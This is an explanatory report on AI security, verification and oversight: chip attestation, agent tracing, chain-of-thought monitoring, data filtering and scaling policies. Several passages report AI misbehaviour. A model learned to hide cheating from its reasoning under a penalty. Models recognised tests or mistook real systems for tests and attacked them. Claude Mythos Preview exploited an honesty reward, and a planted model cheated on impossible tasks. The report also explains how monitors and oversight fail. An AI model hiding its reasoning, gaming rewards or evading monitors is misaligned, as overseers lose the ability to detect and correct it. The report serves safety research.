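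Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, there would be other ways to copy its abilities. For example, someone can explain a better training method in a conversation, without having to move the terabytes of data that weights take up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 routes by which such knowledge could leak. Experts consulted for the paper considered human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, highly feasible for attackers at every level. Reaching the top levels of protection for ideas would mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which many of them would strongly dislike.

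Competitors can also learn from the answers a company sells by training their own models on them, which is called distillation. A joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleges that six Chinese companies did this across millions of exchanges with American models. Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, so it protects a developer's lead less than it might seem to. Weight security still matters because a stolen model is an exact copy that works immediately.

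### How a chip can show what it is running

A government that wants to enforce a rule on AI has to know what is happening inside data centres it does not own. Attestation is a way for a chip to produce evidence about itself that its owner cannot easily fake. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in the chip and keeps a record that lets other people check the chip's signatures.
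2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its system software is an approved version.
3. The approved software calculates a hash of the model and code that the chip loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the original.
4. The verifier, who wants to check the chip, sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, which shows that the report is new.
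5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the models and code it expects.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the internet's standard framework for attestation separates the verifier from the "relying party", the person or body that acts on the result. For example, a technical agency could check the chips and a regulator could decide how to respond.

These steps show what is running. Finding out where it is running takes another method, such as timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a signed reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 300 kilometres away. A verifier can estimate how much someone is running by adding up the reports. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its reports for a 30-day month account for 240,000 chip-days of work. The chips could have done 300,000, so the owner has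 to explain a gap equal to a month's work by 2,000 chips. To show who is responsible, the cloud company has to record which customer is renting each chip, because the signing key identifies only the chip.

Many AI chips already have some of the necessary features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers NVIDIA's H100 the most relevant example, because the protected environment is on the AI chip itself, but finds that attestation still needs research and development before it is good enough for regulation. Current chips protect a customer's data from a cloud company or a hacker. Verification is harder because the chip's owner may be the one cheating and can take the chip apart in private. NVIDIA's commercial security model for its newer Blackwell chips excludes physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and some of the chips' protections depend on a separate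 processor.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that existing chips are secure. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and people found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but a flaw in the hardware may mean replacing the chip. A chip that can sign only with older cryptography may also need replacing, which is a good reason to design new ones around the post-quantum standards. Researchers also need ways to recognise a model when its owner has disguised the code, and to stop the owner from deleting an embarrassing report.

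Chips that companies have already bought limit what chip-based verification can achieve. Suppose every new AI chip from the start of 2028 could produce reliable reports, and the world's total AI computing power doubled every year. By the start of 2031, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the total. But they could still train anything they could train in 2028, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models. Someone who wanted to avoid the rules would collect old chips, so a high share of compliant chips could make the rules look more effective than they are.

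Engineers could instead attach devices to chips that are already in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor, which could check claims about how the AI chip is used or, optionally, enforce rules. Simpler devices could record the traffic between chips or measure their power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a device for attesting a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. That is probably faster than waiting for new chips to replace the old ones, but inspectors would first have to find the old chips and get permission to handle them.

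### Checking agreements between countries

Suppose two rival countries agree to test every large AI model for its ability to help with biological weapons before anyone uses it widely. Each will want to know that the other is complying, but neither will hand over its best models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, from methods that need little cooperation to ones built into hardware. It is harder to check what happens inside a data centre that a country admits to having.

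*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for one country to test another's AI model without exposing secrets. It relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings much like hashes that can later be used to check that a piece of data is unchanged, but don't reveal the data. When the first country trains or runs a model, its hardware produces commitments to the model, code and data, and the second country receives only those. The first country later sends the model, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two countries built and inspected together. Computers there check that the model matches its commitment, so the first country cannot substitute a safer one. They then run the second country's tests, which can also stay secret, and release only the result.

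One version of the scheme would use the security features of existing chips to produce the commitments, and another would use new devices in the data centre's network. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the underlying technology in a small pilot that ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Doing the same between hostile governments is much harder, because each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the neutral data centre, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues suggest making the monitoring devices from older, simpler kinds of chip, which the two countries could manufacture together.

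The estimated lead times for these controls vary. The attached devices might need as little as several months of focused work. It would take several years for chips with new built-in mechanisms to provide a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. Countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify by then, because weapons move around and armies don't want inspectors looking inside them.

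The estimate of several months looks optimistic beside the two to three years in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, although the devices differ. The shorter estimate also covers engineering but not negotiation. The longer one is more credible, partly because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small data centres. But their analysis still depends on governments deciding to make the effort.

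A country could comply with an agreement in its declared data centres and break it in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features inside the chips, two use attached devices, and three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since a government could choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Baker and colleagues expect that a country could evade the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

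Countries have a reason to research verification before they want an agreement. Towards the end of the Cold War, better methods of verifying missiles made new arms-control deals possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. If a serious AI accident suddenly made two governments willing to sign an agreement, they might lose interest during a five-year wait for verification equipment.

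### Tracing AI agents

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim may not know whose agent it was. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intrusion in which the logs show an agent calling itself a version of Claude. That would not show that Anthropic ordered the attack, or even that the agent was Claude. A court cannot consider whether someone was negligent until it knows who sent the agent.

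Each AI agent needs its own cryptographic identifier because two agents running the same release have the same model hash, or fingerprint, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for individual copies, together with a log of each agent's actions and the messages it passes on. If one agent starts 20 others and one of them deletes a database, an investigator can use these records to trace the deletion back to the person who gave the first instruction.

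Identifiers help only when the owner cooperates. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing agents that don't identify themselves. Suppose an agent keeps trying to get into a bank's customer accounts. The bank puts an unusual phrase on a page that the agent will read, and the agent sends the page's contents to the company that runs its model. The bank then asks that company to search a few minutes of its logs for the phrase, and the matching entry leads to one of the company's own customer accounts. The method reliably found the right session in tests with messaging, web and hacking agents, and withstood attempts to alter the planted signals.

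The search depends on a company having logs. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can avoid it completely, and a criminal can use a stolen account. Tracing will therefore probably work better for accidents and careless owners than for the most capable attackers. It is still useful because many agents belong to ordinary businesses that would want to know if one had gone wrong.

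In its simplest form, agent identification is the most mature of these controls. A company can log its own agents now, and one standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, already requires records of the full chain of actions. A system that worked across companies and countries would need shared formats, someone to issue the identifiers, and rules on who may ask for a search. There appears to be no published estimate of how long it would take to build one.

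### Lead times and forecasts

| Control | Published lead time | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of RAND's urgent security measures | About a year | Companies giving them low priority |
| SL5 security | About five years from 2024; the task force aims for 2028 or 2029 | Chip design, construction and staff vetting |
| Devices that attest a chip's location | Two to three years | Finding and reaching chips already in use |
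| New mechanisms inside AI chips | Several years | Slow replacement of older chips |
| Verifying rules on data-centre computing between countries | Five years of serious effort | Governments not making the effort |
| Identifying agents across companies | None published | Disagreement over standards and access |

If the AI Futures Project is right that an AI able to replace the best researchers will probably arrive in 2027, nearly all the longer projects will finish too late for it. A planner who takes that forecast seriously should put the one-year security measures, logs of agents and whistleblower programmes first, though the longer projects would still matter for whatever came afterwards. Slower forecasts leave time for all the projects, but work on secure buildings and new chips needs to start well before anyone is sure they are necessary.

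The estimates are rough. They come mostly from people who think these controls are worth building, and nobody has finished one of the longer projects, so there is no record of how much such projects tend to overrun their estimates.

### Objections

High security slows research. At SL5, staff would work in shielded rooms, two people would have to approve each important operation, and engineers might wait weeks to bring in useful software. A company that did this alone could fall behind its competitors. The task force's plan partly addresses this problem, because preparing a building and influencing a chip's design are much less burdensome than working under SL5 rules every day. But a company under commercial pressure might prepare for SL5 and never switch to it.

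Surveillance and concentration of power are more serious worries. Some proposed chips would stop working without regular permission from a verifier, who could then shut down a rival's AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the verifier see the permissions but not block them. They also limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would exclude ordinary users and most universities. Tracing agents affects many more people, and a government that could demand a search of the logs might use it to identify a critic. Restricting each search to a specific incident and a short period would help, provided someone independent checks the requests.

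Weight security can also concentrate power, because it protects whoever holds the model, including a small group that intends to misuse it. This is a reason to combine weight security with outside inspection, which is difficult but possible under the kind of scheme that Harack and colleagues describe.

Better algorithms could make chip-based rules obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a little over two years from now fewer than 1,000 chips would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10,000 today. For a model that takes 100,000 chips today, the same would be true in nearly four and a half years. A rule that applied only above 1,000 chips would then miss new models with those abilities.

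The rule would still cover the most capable new systems for as long as developers kept using more chips to build them. It would give people a few years to prepare for each new ability before small groups could reproduce it, which is useful but temporary protection. Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, and eventually gaming computers. No technical design seems likely to remove this trade-off between keeping the rule effective and limiting surveillance.

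None of these controls makes a model behave well. A chip can show that a company deployed the same model that passed an agreed test, but not that the test was effective. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of effective technical rules as a separate unsolved problem. An isolated network would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself outside it, but a model that helps with research inside the network could still sabotage the work it has permission to do. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states and against misaligned models overlap substantially, but their draft leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions.

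## Controls inside the AI system: testing on today's models and whether results carry over

A company can finish a secure building before it knows which model will run there, but researchers can't build controls into a model that doesn't exist yet. They develop these controls on substitute models instead. The substitute may be an earlier or smaller model, or one that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they have misbehavior to detect. Researchers may also use a pair of models, with the weaker one standing in for people and the stronger one for a future AI.

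All of this work assumes that results carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers gave mixed evidence for this. Some of the agents' methods still worked on larger models, but one made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Companies also rely on carry-over when they argue that a model is safe. For example, Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 includes an appendix on the model's continuity with past models and a section on newer models.

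### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

People can train a model by judging its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated, on a small scale, what happens when people no longer can. They had a weak model label examples, which it did with many mistakes, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They wanted to find out whether the strong model could do better than the weak one, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, explains.

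The stronger model usually outperformed the weaker model that labeled its training data. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, probably because it had already learned how to do these tasks in pre-training and the labels only had to show it which task people wanted. The gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is closer to how developers train chatbots.

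Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment was easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people doing the same tasks, so its ability was easy to draw out. An ability that no person has might be harder to draw out. A strong model also has little practice at imitating a small model's odd mistakes, but it might reproduce human mistakes very well because it was trained on human writing.

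Overseers can also check a stronger system after training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats this as a contest and rates both sides with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. A player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The researchers measured how performance in four games changed with a system's general ability. They then worked out how often oversight would succeed if the system under supervision was 400 points ahead in general ability.

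| Game | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about hidden flaws in software | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and the stronger model then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each step is easier when the gap between the two models is smaller, but one failure can undermine every later step. If four steps each had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 81% of the time. At 80% per step, it would succeed only 41% of the time. Engels and his co-authors calculated the best number of steps and found that success rates fall further when the system at the top is stronger.

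A control that works half the time is useful as one layer among several, but nobody should depend on it alone. The differences between the games matter as much as the low success rates. The gap in ability was the same in all four games, yet oversight succeeded about five times as often in debate as in finding hidden flaws in code. A good result on one task may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same two models.

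*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study of debate in which weak language models could judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap between them became too large. A dishonest debater can also make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists theoretical work from 2025 on when debate still works despite such arguments. Small models are poorly suited to studying this problem because they don't argue well enough to cause it.

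There is also a whole line of research on getting useful work out of models that developers don't trust.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model cannot easily explain something it has never read about, so a developer filters the training data before training begins. The filter is usually a small model that scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen level.

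Filtering out dangerous documents is hard because they are rare. Suppose a collection has 10 billion documents and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 50,000 dangerous documents. It would also remove about 100 million harmless ones, over 99% of everything it removed. Developers can remove fewer harmless documents by sending the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate filter.

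In the best-known early test, in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such material, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool.

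In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model roughly 400 times larger. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

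Training both versions was expensive, but it made it possible to measure the filter's effect. The unfiltered version, which scored 90.5%, gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, while the filtered version gained 47.7. The filter therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability.

The effect may have been so modest partly because the filter came late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could not have removed what the base had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Biological weapons are probably a better target for filtering because they require particular facts, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at most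 other things.

Moonshot met its stated aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. The unfiltered version would have set a new high among those models, but the released version scored below the 85.7% that Moonshot reports for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek. However, a determined attacker has little reason to choose K3.1 Pro over the stronger DeepSeek model, and someone could retrain K3.1 Pro on the missing material. The 81% figure does not measure how hard that retraining would be.

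The filtering result from small models carried over only loosely to a different danger and a different stage of training. A tenfold improvement on small models in biology may not predict a similar improvement for hacking.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can think only so far in one step of computation, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. Another AI can check this text for signs of cheating or worse. The checker can be a weaker model, since noticing someone writing "let's hack the test" is often easier than understanding the hack. In 2025, GPT-4o could already monitor the stronger o3-mini in this way.

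It is tempting to punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Google did this by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and no released model came out of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

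- Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves increased by 26%.
- The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. Suppose there were 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent. If the 26% increase applies to the number of cases, there were 126 at the end, and about 46 of them were silent, about four times as many as at the start.

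The model could avoid the penalty by solving the problem honestly or by leaving out the incriminating words, and it learned the easier option, which was to leave out the words. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Attempts to keep reasoning away from the grader have repeatedly failed. Anthropic accidentally trained on written reasoning in several percent of its runs, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company traced the mistake to faulty settings in its training system, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

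Even without accidents, written reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two rough measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing anything down, since a model that can do this can also plan without writing. The second is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, since a model with good control could leave out its intentions.

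Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without notes, and so did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could both increase control. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers use all of these methods to make models more capable, so they are unlikely to give them up to make monitoring easier.

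The trend may not be smooth. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist. Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's. If that is right, a company that finds readable reasoning in its own models has learned little about another company's models, and it may not learn much about a new model from its own previous one either.

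### A non-agentic check on agents

The controls described so far try to make a capable agent safe or to catch it misbehaving. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that a different kind of AI should check the agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. It would develop explanations of how the world works, use them to answer questions, and give a probability for each answer. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of that rule. Software would block the action if the chance was too high.

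As an illustration, suppose the online shop's agent has permission to delete accounts that the shop no longer needs. It proposes deleting every account that has been inactive for five years. The checker considers three readings of the rule:

| Reading of "no longer needs" | How plausible | Chance that the deletion breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that nobody uses | 90% | 0.1% |
| Unused accounts with no refund owing | 8% | 2% |
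| Unused accounts that the law allows the shop to delete | 2% | 90% |

Weighting each reading by its plausibility, the average chance of breaking the rule is about 2%, so the deletion goes ahead if the shop only blocks anything above 3%. A more cautious checker would use the worst plausible reading. If it counts every reading that is at least 1% plausible, the highest chance of breaking the rule is 90%, and it blocks the deletion. If it ignores readings that are less than 5% plausible, the highest chance is 2%, and it allows the deletion. Someone has to choose that cut-off, and a very low cut-off would block so much ordinary work that the shop would probably switch the checker off.

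*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* covers related work on choosing limits. It combines older methods for making agents cautious with conformal methods. Researchers first developed the older methods in very simple simulated settings. Conformal methods use past cases to set a limit with a known error rate. For example, developers could have the checker score 99 known unsafe actions for danger, then block any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. A new unsafe action would then have a 5% chance of getting through.

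That guarantee holds only if the new action comes from the same source as the old ones. A more capable agent may think of unsafe actions unlike any of the 99, in which case the 5% figure would no longer apply. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that results carry over, which is what a planner wants to establish.

Non-agentic AI has much less experimental support than the other three methods. No published trial appears to have tested such a checker supervising a leading agent, so there is no figure to compare with Moonshot's or Google's. The method also faces objections in principle. The checker has to understand the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, so it would have to be very capable. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. If developers build it from a language model,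 it may pick up goals from human writing, and they would need a way to check that it hadn't.

Researchers could test some of this now by building a checker from a current model and giving it a list of actions, including dangerous ones split into harmless-looking steps. They could then measure how many of the dangerous actions it catches as the agent becomes stronger. This would at least show whether the checker must become stronger too.

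### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A weak model that lacks this ability will behave the same way in tests and in real use. A stronger model may not, so a test that worked on the weak model can fail on the stronger one without any visible sign.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, 1,000 of them should reveal about 20 cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 90% of them, they should reveal about two. If it recognises 99%, there is an 82% chance that they will reveal none at all. So if each generation of models recognises more tests, test results will improve even if behaviour in real use stays the same.

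Models' awareness of being tested has already affected real assessments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Google's assessment of whether Argon could help with chemical or biological weapons now has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

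A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a test. In July 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests run by an outside company. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's finding that the model kept reasoning that it was in a training environment long after the evidence suggested otherwise. It did not make the checks that would have settled the question. A model that behaves well only when it thinks its actions have real effects may therefore do damage when it wrongly thinks it is being tested.

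Testers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as fictional company names, or build tests from records of real use. They can also tell the model that the situation is real in half the tests and that it is a test in the other half. A large difference in behaviour would show that the results cannot be trusted, but a small one is weaker evidence that they can be, because the model may not believe what it is told.

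### New training methods and missing abilities

Researchers usually study whether results carry over by making the same kind of model larger, but the next model may also have a different design. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. A model with this design passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told his followers that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

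OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). He had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The Information's source did not think the limitation was necessarily significant in Astra itself. But more intensive use of the technique could make years of results about written reasoning much less relevant, and experiments on the older design would not have shown when that would happen.

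Smaller changes can also affect whether a control carries over. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that Gemini's safety behaviour depends heavily on supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A developer who changed that stage to improve coding could weaken a control without changing anything labelled as safety.

Controls can even stop working during a single training run. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. It could do this because the behaviour appeared gradually and someone was monitoring the training. Mowshowitz worries that later problems may appear suddenly.

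Some failures need an ability that the substitute doesn't have. Engels and his co-authors describe performance in each oversight game as a line that is flat at both ends. At the bottom the system is too weak to play the game, in the middle its score rises with general ability, and at the top it can hardly improve. Someone who has only weak models sees the flat part at the bottom and may conclude that more ability makes no difference. But a dangerous ability can rise a long way between one model and its successor, as it did from K3's 33.3% to K3.1 Pro's 81%.

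Researchers can sometimes give the substitute an ability it lacks. They can give it a password that a stronger model might steal, put dangerous facts in its instructions, or tell it exactly how the monitor works. Anthropic went further and trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 tasks known to reward cheating. Its rate of cheating on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from 37% to 97%. It seemed normal in ordinary conversation, and it scored slightly better than before on the automated alignment test.

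The test missed a fault that the researchers had planted, so a good grade from the same test is weak evidence that the next model doesn't have the fault. Planting faults also has a carry-over problem, since a fault that develops on its own in a stronger model may look quite different from a planted one.

### When to trust a result on the next model

The most convincing evidence would be a prediction that researchers registered before anyone tested the new model. Suppose a monitor missed 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% of planted sabotage in four successive models. Its developers could predict that it will miss between 10% and 16% in the fifth, register that range with an outside body, and state in advance that they will not rely on the monitor if it misses more than 20%. A result of 13% would give good reason to trust their understanding of the monitor, even though the monitor was getting worse. A result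 of 2% should worry them a little, because it could mean that the new model had recognised the test.

OpenAI made a prediction of this general kind when it concluded that models will become harder to monitor. But its summary gives no figure or date. The prediction is therefore too imprecise to be useful, because almost any decline in monitorability would confirm it.

One successful prediction is not enough to show that a method can predict how controls will perform on later models. A method that is right only half the time would still get four out of four predictions right about 6% of the time, and only a few new generations of model appear each year. Researchers can get more evidence without waiting for new models by testing on ones that already exist. They develop a control on models from 2024, without looking at how it performs on later ones, write down what they expect for models from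 2025 and 2026, and then run the tests. However, researchers who lived through those years will find it hard to set aside what they know about later developments when they make their predictions.

The tests should include at least one change of design or training method, because such a change is the most likely cause of failure and tests that only increase the model's size would not cover it. Where possible, testers should also test a version without the control for comparison, as Moonshot and Google did in their experiments. They should also plant several kinds of faults and report how many they found.

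The amount of evidence a planner needs also depends on what happens if the prediction is wrong. If a data filter is half as effective as expected, it does limited harm as long as the developer finds out before publishing the weights, because it can still withhold them. It is much worse if a checker fails when it is the only safeguard stopping an agent from disrupting a power grid. It makes sense to use a new in-built control first where other controls would catch its failures, and to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes how it trains the model.

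## Rules, capability thresholds and emergency plans written in advance

An effective safety control is of little use if nobody is required to turn it on. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products against the same kind of attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that these safeguards would have prevented the breach, but the agents involved were running in an evaluation without them. Developers and legislators try to avoid such gaps by deciding in advance which controls must be in place at which point, and what happens if they aren't.

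### If-then commitments

Most of these rules have the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". For example, if a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer must have strong filters before releasing it. This form appeals to people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive, because those who doubt it will be soon give up little by agreeing to rules that mostly require action only once the abilities appear. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

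A usable commitment to have safeguards in place when a model reaches a dangerous capability needs a test for that capability, a description of the safeguards exact enough for someone to check, and a deadline, such as before release. It also has to specify who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready. Usually the company promises to halt.

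The threshold also has to leave enough time to build the safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. By 7 August it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, was Critical. A company that began preparing for Critical only when it reached High would have had six months, while RAND estimated that most of the security measures it considered urgent would take about a year.

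*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a significant buffer between the level of capability that staff must report and the level at which development must stop. The faster models improve, the wider that buffer has to be.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It described safeguards for ASL-3, which covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training if the safeguards fell behind.

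The ASL-3 commitment worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards it had outlined twenty months earlier. These included filters for weapons-related content and tighter security for the model's weights. But about a week before the release, the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders who already had access to systems handling the weights. There may have been good reasons for the change, since insiders are hard to stop, but a rule doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can edit it days before it applies.

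Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 in October 2024, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher standard. In March 2025 it described some abilities that would probably require ASL-4 but left the matching safeguards to a future update. Hastings-Woodhouse still considered ASL-4 unspecified that September, although Anthropic expected to reach it within two years.

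In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced much of the policy because, it said, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and the highest levels of security seemed unachievable for one company acting alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but thought that would defeat the purpose.

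The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest requirements are now recommendations. Roughly, the company would delay development if it were leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the goals may change, though the company will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

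In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company could do both without making any model safer, although Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the research projects.

Outside scrutiny has improved more. Since the end of April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. METR's blunt review of the August report suggests this power could be useful.

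GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thought it was better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change to its pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, other leading developers had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, though Anthropic's change may not have been the cause.

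Anthropic kept its promise to use safeguards it could already describe, but dropped its commitment to describe ones that nobody knew how to build. An if-then commitment can make a company adopt a known control at the right time, but it can't produce the research needed to build an unknown one. A company that reaches the threshold without that research has to halt or change the rule.

### OpenAI's Critical level

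The best outside evidence about OpenAI's Critical level comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

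AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show the models' capabilities, which are what a capability threshold is based on, but not what a criminal could do with the public version.

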